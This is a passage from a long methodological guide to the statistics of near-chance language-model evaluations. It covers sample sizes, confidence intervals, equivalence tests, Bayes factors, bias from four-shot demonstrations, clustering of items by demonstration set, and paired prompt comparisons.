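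For a small advantage d over 0.5, a one-sided test requires about 1.55/d² items. An advantage of 0.10 requires about 150 items, 0.05 about 620, and 0.01 about 15,500. Researchers who can't change the number of items can instead calculate the lowest true accuracy the test reliably detects, as in the last column of the table. With 100 items, it is about 0.63.

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The example uses a two-sided test, as the figure of 2,180 does, but it needs fewer questions because it puts the variance per question at 1/9. It assumes that each question receives a fractional score and that the two models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the variation cancels in the comparison.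 When right-or-wrong marks near 0.5 are compared with a fixed chance level, the variance is 1/4. Miller's formula then gives 2,180, so a test with 1,000 questions is too small to detect a three-point difference from chance with 80% power.

#### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Yes-or-no tests can use fractional scores. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the model answers in its first token, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

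This can greatly reduce the number of items needed to test a model near chance. Suppose the probabilities of yes and no are rescaled to add up to 1, and the probability of the right answer then has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2 over the population of items. The variance per item is then 0.04 instead of 0.25, and a one-sided test needs about 275 items for 80% power.

The average probability a model gives the right answer differs from the share of items on which it gives the right answer the higher probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on a few items and 0.49 on the rest would average above 0.5 but give the wrong answer the higher probability on most items. Researchers should decide beforehand which of the two to measure, and label it correctly.

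Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely answer more often. In one example, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and setting the temperature to zero rounds each one to 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

#### Where test sizes come from

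*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* notes that researchers who evaluate language models rarely plan sample sizes and usually use however many items an existing data set contains. This can result in very low power, even for rates far from 0.5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and a successor that does so half as often. Comparing the two would detect the improvement 14.9% of the time with XSTest, which has 250 prompts, and 59.3% of the time with SafetyBench, which has 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one.

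For a new kind of task, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises running a pilot to estimate the variance, calculating the sample size from it, and adding a margin. The pilot is hardly needed when items are marked right or wrong and accuracy is near 0.5, because the variance is then close to its maximum of 0.25. A pilot is still useful for fractional scores and for estimating how strongly scores on related items correlate.

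### Confidence intervals and the central limit theorem

A p-value concerns a single hypothesis, that the true accuracy is 0.5, so a confidence interval is usually more helpful. Four methods of calculating one are common for right-or-wrong marks:

- The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is s ± 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem and calculates the standard error from the observed score s.
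- The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy t for which s lies within 1.96√(t(1 − t)/n) of t, so each candidate accuracy gets its own standard error. The centre moves slightly towards 0.5, as if the researcher had added about two right and two wrong answers.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every true accuracy that an exact binomial test would not reject, with 2.5% allowed for error on each side.
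- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, k right answers out of n lead to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The interval is the middle 95% of it.

| Method | 53 of 100 right | 20 of 20 right | 4 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
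| Normal (Wald) | 0.432 to 0.628 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Wilson | 0.433 to 0.625 | 0.839 to 1.000 | 0.510 to 1.000 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.428 to 0.631 | 0.832 to 1.000 | 0.398 to 1.000 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.433 to 0.625 | 0.839 to 0.999 | 0.478 to 0.995 |

The choice of interval hardly matters for a score of 53 out of 100. But the normal interval has zero width for a perfect score, which would mean that 20 correct answers out of 20 are enough to show that the model never makes a mistake.

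Researchers disagree about using these methods to evaluate language models. Miller advises computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and printing them in parentheses under each score. Miller considers bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test items, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. Miller argues that the central limit theorem applies to any test that has many questions and whose scores have finite variance.

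Bowyer and colleagues object that important tests often don't have many questions. They accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of items, but argue that it fails below a few hundred. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1. For each one, they generated 200 artificial data sets with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained it less often than they should have. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended rate even with few items, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. On a real test of tool use with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others had zero width.

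The main simulation averages over all true accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the normal interval performs worst. An exact calculation for 100 items and a true accuracy of 0.95 shows that nominal 95% normal intervals contain the true value only 87.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Wilson intervals. At a true accuracy of 0.5, both contain it 94.3% of the time. With 100 items, the normal, Wilson and Bayesian intervals all exclude 0.5 when there are at least 60 or at most 40 right answers. Clopper-Pearson intervals exclude it when there are at least 61 or at most 39. A score of 53 out of 100 therefore does not differ significantly from chance under any of the four methods.

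Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found a similar pattern in simulations with 10 to 250 items. With fewer than 50 items and true proportions between 0.5 and 0.7, normal 95% intervals often contained the true value only about 92.5% of the time. At higher proportions, the rate was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

On tiny tests, the choice of method can change the conclusion even for scores in the middle of the scale. With 8 right out of 10, the normal interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05 and excludes 0.5, although the exact one-sided p-value is 0.055. The Wilson interval includes 0.5 for that score, but it excludes 0.5 at 4 out of 4, which a guesser gets one time in 16. With so few items, the exact test is a safer way to judge whether luck could explain the score.

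*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports new simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. The results support the Wilson interval for a single score on right-or-wrong items, and Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues on a different problem, comparing two models on the same questions. An older method by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases of that problem than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, and it ran much faster.

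The Wilson interval is therefore a sensible default. It needs no extra data, agrees with the normal interval near 0.5, and still works at 0 and 1. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) used it to report intervals of 0.886 to 1 for behaviours that models showed in all 30 trials and 0 to 0.114 for behaviours they showed in none. The normal interval would have had zero width in both cases.

### Why passing scores from small tests are too high

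With 100 items, only scores of 0.59 or more pass the test against chance. If a model's true accuracy is 0.53, every passing score overstates its true advantage over chance, 0.03, at least threefold. The average passing score is about 0.61, an apparent advantage of 0.11.

The average of all the scores is 0.53, so the test itself is unbiased. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant scores. If researchers publish only those, readers will see an accuracy of about 0.61. Anyone who plans a replication around that figure will choose far too few items, and the replication will probably fail.

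With more test items, passing scores overstate the true accuracy less, because the threshold for passing is lower and more measurements clear it. For a true accuracy of 0.53, the average passing score is about 0.58 with 200 items, 0.55 with 500, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.534 with 1,750, where the power is 80%.

A two-sided test with low power can also get the direction wrong. With 100 items, a model with a true accuracy of 0.53 scores 0.60 or more about 10% of the time and 0.40 or less about 0.6% of the time. So about 6% of its significant results would falsely suggest that it does worse than guessing.

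*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an underpowered study misses most real effects, and that the effects it does report are less trustworthy. For example, suppose a model is tested on 1,000 tasks with 100 items each. It guesses on half of the tasks and has a true accuracy of 0.53 on the other half. About 22 of the guessed tasks would pass by luck, and about 68 of the others would pass. About a quarter of the passing results would then come from tasks on which the model has no ability. With 1,750 items per task, the share would be about 6%.

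### Showing that a model is close to chance

A score that fails the test against chance is consistent with guessing but does not prove it. For example, a score of 53 out of 100 is also consistent with a true accuracy of 0.60, which most researchers would consider a clear ability.

Some recent papers report their own null results with this caution. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how language models' stored memories drift, found no significant change in its drift score after adding a disambiguation step (difference 0.0088, 95% interval −0.014 to 0.033). With 172 pairs of measurements, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes from its power analysis that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many measurements. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies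 Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls a correlation of −0.16 across six models inconclusive, because its interval ran from about −0.85 to 0.70.

Showing that a model is near chance requires an equivalence test. No test can prove that the true accuracy is exactly 0.5, because 0.5001 would always fit the data almost as well. Researchers therefore choose a margin around 0.5 within which they would treat the model as effectively guessing. With a margin of 0.03, they try to show that the true accuracy lies between 0.47 and 0.53.

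The procedure uses two one-sided tests. One takes as its null hypothesis that the true accuracy is 0.53 or higher, and the other that it is 0.47 or lower. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the researchers may claim equivalence. This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.47 and 0.53. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.)

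The score has to be within 0.03 − 1.645 × 0.5/√n of 0.5. With fewer than about 750 items this quantity is negative, so no score can establish equivalence, not even exactly 0.5. For 80% power when the model really is guessing, the score must fall inside the allowed range 80% of the time. It can miss on either side, with a 10% chance each, so the relevant value from the normal distribution is 1.282 rather than 0.842:

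0.03 = (1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5/√n, so √n = 48.8 and n ≈ 2,400.

With 2,400 items, any result from 1,169 to 1,231 right answers (about 0.487 to 0.513) establishes equivalence. A researcher who only needs to rule out an advantage of 0.03 or more over chance can drop the lower test, and about 1,700 items are then enough.

The ordinary test alone gives a "not significant" result both when accuracy is close to chance and when there are too few items to tell. Running the equivalence test as well separates these cases. The score of 53 out of 100 passes neither test, since its 90% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.61, and the right conclusion is that the test had too few items. A score of 1,200 out of 2,400 passes only the equivalence test. A score of 5,100 out of 10,000 passes both, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023 and a 90% interval from 0.502 to 0.518. The model's accuracy is then very probably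 above chance, but by less than the margin.

### Bayes factors for 530 out of 1,000

Bayes factors are another way to compare the hypothesis that a model is guessing with the hypothesis that it has some ability. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Unlike a p-value, it can favour the hypothesis of guessing. Because "the model has some ability" does not predict any particular score, the analyst must also specify which accuracies are plausible under that hypothesis, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

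If a model gets 530 of 1,000 answers right, the one-sided p-value is 0.031. A guesser gets exactly 530 right with probability 0.00417. If we assume that a model that is not guessing is equally likely to have any true accuracy between 0 and 1, then every number of right answers from 0 to 1,000 has the same probability for that model, 1/1,001 or about 0.00100. Under this assumption, a score of 530 is 4.2 times as probable if the model is guessing as it is if the model is not.

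Suppose instead that the ability, if it exists, is weak, and that every true accuracy between 0.5 and 0.6 is equally plausible. Within that range, this prior is ten times as dense as the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, a score of 530 puts 97% of the probability in the same range. The average probability of 530 right answers is then 10 × 0.97/1,001, or about 0.0097, which is 2.3 times as high as for a guesser, so the same score now favours ability.

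| What "not guessing" means | Probability of exactly 530 right | Bayes factor | Probability of ability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any accuracy from 0 to 1 | 0.0010 | 4.2 in favour of chance | 19% |
| Any accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0097 | 2.3 in favour of ability | 70% |

The wide prior does badly because it puts most of its probability on accuracies that the data rule out, such as 0.2 or 0.9. Using it tests whether guessing explains the score better than an accuracy about which nothing was known. The narrower prior is more reasonable for a hard task on which earlier models scored close to 0.5. But researchers have to choose it before they see the score, because a prior fitted to the result will always make the evidence against guessing look stronger.

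The largest Bayes factor any prior can give for this score is 6.1. Getting it would mean cheating by setting the alternative hypothesis to exactly 0.53, the observed accuracy. A p-value of 0.031 is therefore more modest evidence than many readers suppose. For 53 out of 100, the prior from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a Bayes factor of 0.97, which should barely change the reader's opinion.

A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should state the prior and preferably also give the Bayes factor under a second reasonable prior. If the two Bayes factors favor different hypotheses, as they do here, the data are inconclusive.

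### Detectable and important advantages

With enough items, any advantage becomes statistically significant. On a test with 100,000 items, a score of 0.503 passes the one-sided test. A small p-value is evidence that an advantage exists, but it doesn't show whether the advantage is large enough to matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises separating statistical from engineering importance while designing the evaluation. For a near-chance test, that means choosing in advance the smallest advantage that would change a decision. That number is then used as both the target of the power calculation and the margin of the equivalence test.

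One way to judge the size of an advantage over chance is to assume that the model answers a share w of the items correctly and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then w + (1 − w)/2, so an accuracy of 0.53 corresponds to w = 0.06. An advantage this small is of little use to someone who wants to rely on the model for individual questions. It may matter more to someone who had assumed that the model could only pick at random, for instance because the answers were supposed to be absent from its training data.

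Combining many measurements of a weak signal can also make it strong. Suppose a probe reads the same yes-or-no fact from the activations at each of 1,001 positions in a document, and is right 53% of the time at each position. The majority of the 1,001 readings would be right about 97% of the time if errors at different positions were independent, but only 53% of the time if the probe were always either right at every position or wrong at every position. Real probes fall somewhere in between, so their accuracy on whole documents has to be measured separately, with whole documents as the test items.

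## How four in-context examples move the score

The significance tests and sample-size calculations for a single score treat the prompt as fixed. Changing the four demonstrations can move the same model's score on the same test items by several points, and occasionally by dozens. A small p-value for one prompt may therefore be poor evidence of how the model performs with other prompts for the same task.

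Four randomly drawn examples often have unbalanced labels. If the pool is large and has equal numbers of yes and no labels, the four labels behave like four coin tosses. A random four-shot prompt then has a 2-2 split 37.5% of the time, a 3-1 split 50% of the time, and a 4-0 split 12.5% of the time.

### Biases towards one answer

The best-known demonstration of the problem used GPT-3, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested the model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

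Zhao and colleagues traced the swings in accuracy to three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common answer among the demonstrations. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias: after three positive demonstrations and a final negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Common-token bias is a tendency to give answers that were common in the training text, whatever the demonstrations contain. On a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The wording of the two answers can therefore affect the score. The layout of the prompt can also matter. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 further formats for SST-2, and some did better on average, but accuracy still varied widely between demonstration sets in all of them.

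The biases usually shift the probabilities of all items in the same direction. For one SST-2 prompt, the model gave "positive" a high probability so often that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 0.68, it would have been 94% accurate.

A shift like this can lower a fairly able model's accuracy to 0.53. Suppose a model's evidence for "yes" follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for yes-items and −0.5 for no-items, and the model says yes whenever the evidence is above zero. On a balanced test it is right 69% of the time. Suppose a lopsided demonstration set then adds 2 to the evidence on every item. The model now gets 99.4% of the yes-items right but only 6.7% of the no-items, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 0.53. AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, is 0.76 with or without the shift. When the probabilities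 are available, AUROC is worth computing for any near-chance score in which one answer dominates.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed correcting the model's probabilities. They replaced the question with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then divided each answer's probability on the real questions by its probability on that string. In one two-answer prompt with two demonstrations, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% on the string, so the correction amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. The correction needs no labelled data, so it cannot overfit the test, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

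### Evidence from newer models

Swings as large as GPT-3's are less common in later results. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5 Nano. For each task they drew ten demonstration sets, arranged each in ten orders, and scored every prompt on the same 500 items. Changing the set produced an average standard deviation of 2.25 percentage points, and changing only the order produced 1.97. GPT-5 Nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to the choice of demonstrations (1.98). None of the classification tasks was binary, though, and every prompt had at least eight demonstrations, so the figures for four-shot yes-or-no tests may differ.

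The direction of a position effect also depends on the model. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which ChatGPT mostly favoured the labels listed earliest, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias.

Estimates of the effect of format vary even more. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another, found that minor rewording had a small but measurable effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 76-point spread in accuracy from formatting alone, reported by Sclar and colleagues in 2024. In Messing's own test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, four prompt wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Because the effect varies so widely, researchers have to measure it on their own task.

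Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, show how misleading a single draw can be. One model answered questions about videos, and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The paper defines accuracy as the share of answers the judge accepted. Without demonstrations, accuracy was 55.11% on one of the two data sets. With a single demonstration, the first draw raised it by 16.09 points, and four more draws changed it by 3.63, −2.05, 8.45 and 3.29 points. The mean gain was 5.88 points with a standard error of 3.05 (t = 1.93 and, with only five draws, p = 0.126). The first draw's 16-point gain was lucky, but the demonstration may still have helped, since the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from about −2.6 to 14.3 points.

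In the same experiment, Ahmad and colleagues also isolated the effect of label balance in four-shot prompts by keeping 200 answers fixed and changing only the demonstrations. Two human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers, with another language model settling their disagreements. The judge accepted 55.0% and 55.5% after balanced demonstrations, 58.0% after one yes and three noes, and 86.0% after three yeses and one no.

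After the three-yes set, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, so it agreed with the human verdict on 63.5% of all answers. Agreement under the other three sets ranged from 59.0% to 68.5%, so the extra acceptances were no sign of better judgement. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so mostly-yes examples reinforced that lean while mostly-no examples had to overcome it. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin because only one set tested each kind of imbalance, and the three-yes set also had a different mix of question types.

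### What four labels can teach

Even an unbiased model may score near 0.5 because four demonstrations don't contain enough information. Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so four labels can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 possibilities.

Suppose the right answers follow one of 256 equally likely rules, and each rule labels each possible question yes or no as if by a separate coin toss. Identifying the rule takes eight bits. The true rule always fits the four demonstrations, and each of the other 255 fits by luck with probability 1/16. On average,

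1 + 255/16 = 16.9

rules survive. An ideal learner, which knows all 256 rules and reasons perfectly, answers each new question by taking a vote among the survivors. With 17 survivors, the majority agrees with the true rule with probability

0.5 + C(16, 8)/2¹⁷ = 0.598.

Averaging over the possible numbers of survivors gives nearly the same result, about 0.60. So no learner can beat guessing by more than about 0.10, and a model that scores 0.53 has achieved nearly a third of that gain.

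| Demonstrations | Average number of surviving rules | Accuracy of an ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 65 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.004 | 0.999 |

With no demonstrations (top row), the ideal learner scores 0.525, because the 256 rules rarely split evenly on a question and it can pick the answer that most of them give. Most of a 0.03 gain over guessing could therefore come from knowing which rules are plausible, with little learning from the prompt.

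The ceiling depends heavily on the number of candidate rules. With only 16, an ideal learner would score 0.84 after four demonstrations. GPT-3 could reach 93.4% on SST-2 with four demonstrations because it had already learned about sentiment from its training text and only had to recognise the task. The count of four bits assumes that researchers chose the questions without regard to the rule. If both demonstrations labelled "yes" contain the word "lizard" and the others don't, a learner can get information from the questions as well as the labels.

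For tasks with arbitrary rules, four examples are often too few even for people. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built tasks from 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'", applied to strings of five words or numbers. Using a small tool for solving the tasks by hand, they found that a person needed at least 16 examples, eight that fitted the rule and eight that didn't, to deduce every rule. They report no sample of participants, so this is an informal check, and the easier rules may have taken fewer. GPT-3's average accuracy on the same tasks rose considerably between 2 and 32 examples and then levelled off.

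More recent models show a similar pattern on a practical task. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested whether models could separate advertisements for illegal goods and services from harmless text, using up to 128 random demonstrations and ten random seeds. Mistral, Llama and Qwen models improved steadily up to 32 demonstrations and then levelled off. The scores of two small Phi-3 models fluctuated with few demonstrations and rose sharply between 16 and 32. A near-chance score with four demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a model could not learn the task from 32.

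### Variation from items, demonstrations and sampled answers

Three things can change between one measurement and the next: the test items, the demonstration set, and the answer that the model happens to sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between items from everything else by the law of total variance:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

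Data variance measures how much the model's expected score varies from question to question. Prediction variance is the variance in its score when it answers the same question repeatedly, averaged over all questions.

For example, suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half the items and 21% of the time on the other half, which gives an accuracy of 0.53. Each half's accuracy differs from the average by 0.32, so the data variance is 0.32² = 0.10. The variance on a fixed question is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13 in the first half and 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.17 in the second, so the prediction variance is about 0.15. The two variances add up to 0.25, which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong score when accuracy is near chance.

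Wang counts changes to the prompt as part of prediction variance, provided that each question gets its own draw. The usual formula, which divides this variance by the number of questions, requires the noise on different questions to be independent. Sharing one demonstration set across all the questions breaks this condition. If the set biases the model towards yes, it does so on every question, so adding questions will not average the bias out.

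*Stability of In-Context Learning* (Wang and Xia, 2026) defines stability by this kind of redraw. In-context learning is stable for a question if two independently drawn demonstration sets are very likely to give similar distributions over the answers. Wang and Xia consider direct measurement impractical at large scale because it takes many repeated queries, but a researcher with one small yes-or-no task can usually run them.

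Messing splits the variance further, and includes terms for judges and temperature settings. For one model at a fixed temperature, with answers marked against a key, the variance of the measured accuracy reduces to

V(item)/N + V(set)/D + V(pair)/P + V(answer)/T.

N is the number of different items, D the number of demonstration sets, P the number of different item-and-set pairs, and T the total number of answers. V(set) measures how much average accuracy differs between sets. V(pair) measures how much particular sets make particular items easier or harder, and V(answer) measures the variation from random sampling when the prompt stays the same. Researchers can shrink each component only by increasing the number it is divided by.

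### Clustering and the effective number of items

Suppose researchers draw ten demonstration sets and use each with 100 different test items. The model gets 530 of the 1,000 items right. If all 1,000 were independent, the score would be 1.9 standard errors above chance (0.03/0.0158).

Items that share a demonstration set form a cluster, and their marks are correlated if some sets work better than others. The within-set correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between sets. With m items per set, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

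1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 100 and ρ = 0.02, this is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The 1,000 items provide as much information as 1,000/2.98 = 336 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.5/√336 = 0.0273, so the score is only 1.1 standard errors above chance. Its one-sided p-value increases from 0.03 to 0.14.

Even a correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 7 points between sets. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar standard deviation, 6.81 points, between their five single demonstrations. The average in Li and colleagues' experiments, 2.25 points, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.002 on a task with accuracy near 0.5.

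| Within-set correlation | Standard deviation between sets | Effective number of items | z for 0.53 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.022 | 835 | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.071 | 336 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.06 | 0.122 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

A few sets of examples give only a rough estimate of the correlation. Ahmad and colleagues' four-shot acceptance rates on the full test had a standard deviation of 1.97 points without the set with three yeses. Including that set raises the standard deviation to 11.8 points and the correlation to about 0.06. Anyone who had not drawn such a set would have thought the choice of examples hardly mattered.

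Adding items to each set helps only up to a point, because the effective number of items approaches D/ρ as m grows. For ten sets and a correlation of 0.02, that limit is 500. Detecting a true accuracy of 0.53 with 80% power takes about 1,715 independent items, which at that correlation would require at least 35 demonstration sets, however many items each contained. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that leave out variation between prompts and judges contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a value specific to one set-up.

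Researchers can calculate a clustered standard error from the marks. Miller's formula for related questions works equally well with demonstration sets as the clusters. They subtract the overall accuracy from every mark, add up the results within each set and square each sum. They then add the squares, take the square root and divide by the total number of items. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this kind of correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The formula is unreliable with few clusters, so for ten sets with 100 different items each, a simpler method is to treat the ten accuracies as ten measurements and apply a t-test with nine degrees of freedom.

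#### Which hypothesis the correction tests

If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, its expected accuracy on a balanced test is 0.5 with every demonstration set, no matter how often it outputs yes. Accuracy then doesn't vary systematically between sets, and the within-set correlation is zero. The uncorrected p-value of 0.03 is therefore still valid evidence against complete guessing.

The corrected test addresses another hypothesis, that average accuracy over demonstration sets is 0.5. Suppose 57% of long test questions have the answer yes, and 57% of short ones have the answer no. The demonstrations come from a different pool, in which length and answer are unrelated. A model that copies the length pattern in its prompt will score 0.57 with some sets and 0.43 with others. Its average is 0.5, but the standard deviation between sets is 0.07 and the correlation is about 0.02. An uncorrected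 test on ten sets would too often find a significant advantage, and another ten sets might well reverse it. Researchers claiming that a model can do a task from four demonstrations need the corrected test.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Asking the same 100 items under ten prompts produces 1,000 answers, but the sample is still 100 items, as it is with repeated runs. Averaging over more prompts reduces the effect of variation between demonstration sets, but the variance between items is still divided by 100, not 1,000.

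The variance formula shows how much this costs. Take the example with a data variance of 0.10 and a prediction variance of 0.15, and suppose the latter consists of 0.005 between sets, 0.045 for item-and-set pairs, and 0.10 for sampled answers. Each of the following designs uses 1,000 answers:

| Design | Standard error | Equivalent independent items | z for 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, each with its own set | 0.016 | 1,000 | 1.90 |
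| 1,000 items, ten sets with 100 items each | 0.027 | 336 | 1.10 |
| 100 items, each asked with ten new sets | 0.034 | 217 | 0.88 |
| 100 items, all asked with the same ten sets | 0.041 | 152 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 items, one set | 0.072 | 48 | 0.41 |
| 100 items, one set, ten answers each | 0.081 | 38 | 0.37 |

These standard errors apply to average accuracy over all the items and demonstration sets that the researchers might have drawn. Someone who will use only one prompt can ignore the variation between sets, and 1,000 items scored with that prompt then give 1,000 independent observations.

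Experiments and theory both favour new items over repeated answers. With a budget of model calls on MMLU, Messing compared asking each question three times, asking more questions once each, and an allocation based on a pilot. Asking three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based allocation, which used up the new questions before turning to new prompt wordings. At larger budgets, the pilot-based allocation had half the error of the method that stopped improving when the questions ran out. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves a similar result for its own measure of how models differ. If adding independent prompts takes no extra resources, the best way to use a fixed number of responses is to collect one per prompt.

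For a four-shot yes-or-no test, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns one particular prompt or four-shot performance in general. For one prompt, keep it fixed and spend everything on new items.
2. Otherwise, set aside a large pool of demonstrations that contains no test items. Decide whether to draw four at random or two of each label, and shuffle the order each time. Requiring two of each removes majority-label bias, but the result then applies only to balanced prompts.
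3. Run a small pilot in which every item meets every set, such as 50 items, ten sets and two answers to each prompt, and estimate the four variances. The repeated answers are necessary. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out for tests scored by language-model judges, a design with a single run cannot measure its own noise.
4. Spend the main budget on new items, with a newly drawn demonstration set and one answer for each.
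5. When the items run out, ask them again with new sets. Repeat an identical prompt only if the pilot shows that sampled answers vary a lot and the demonstrations cannot change.
6. Average the marks for each item before calculating the standard error, and report the numbers of items, sets and answers separately.

The pilot uses only ten sets, so its estimate of the variation between them is rough. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. This matters less because step 4 gives every item its own set whatever the pilot finds. But step 4 doesn't show how individual sets perform, so researchers who want to choose the best one need another design. Sets drawn from a pool of 20 handwritten demonstrations will also overlap heavily, so their results will not be fully independent.

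### Comparing two prompts on the same items

Comparing accuracy with 0.5 can show that a model does better than guessing, but not whether the demonstrations contributed. To test whether the model learned from them, researchers should compare two prompts on the same test items.

Suppose the model gets 530 of 1,000 items right with four demonstrations and 500 right with none (zero-shot). If we treat these as separate samples, the accuracy difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.022, so z = 1.3. But if both prompts lead to the same mark on 800 items, only the other 200 can distinguish them. To account for the 30-item gap, the model must get 115 of these right only with the four-shot prompt and 85 right only with the zero-shot prompt. If neither prompt were better, each of the 200 items would be equally likely to favor either prompt. The exact binomial test for 115 out of 200 gives a one-sided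 p-value of about 0.02. The paired standard error is about √200/1000 = 0.014, so z = 2.1.

Pairing helps most when the two prompts get mostly the same items right. If they disagree on 20% of the items, detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% power takes about 1,370 items in a paired test, compared with about 3,430 for each prompt in an unpaired one. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, two models with accuracy near 0.5 must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison and by 8 points in a paired one. If researchers also average over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. The demonstrations should still vary from item to item, because a single lucky set would favour the four-shot prompt throughout the test.

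Demonstrations convey the topic, the format and the two permitted answers as well as the labels, so a model may score lower with a zero-shot prompt than with a four-shot prompt merely because more of its replies are unreadable. A better control for learning is a shuffled-label prompt, which contains the same four questions with some labels wrong. (The label-shuffle test instead reassigns the labels of the test items.) In a balanced set, researchers can swap one yes-question with one no-question and leave the sequence of labels unchanged. Two demonstrations are then right and two wrong, and any majority-label or recency bias should affect the correct and shuffled prompts in much the same way. Reversing all four labels would be a less neutral control, because a model that learns from its demonstrations might learn the opposite rule and score below 0.5.

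If accuracy is the same with true and shuffled labels, the model probably gained little from how the questions were paired with answers. This would be consistent with a finding by Min and colleagues (2022), cited by Ahmad and colleagues, that the proportions of the labels in the demonstrations influenced a model's output more than whether the labels were correct.

Neither control can replace the test against chance. A model that can already do the task without examples may score 0.53 under all three prompts, and the paired differences would then be zero even though the model does better than guessing.

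## Allowing for the best of many prompts, layers or seeds

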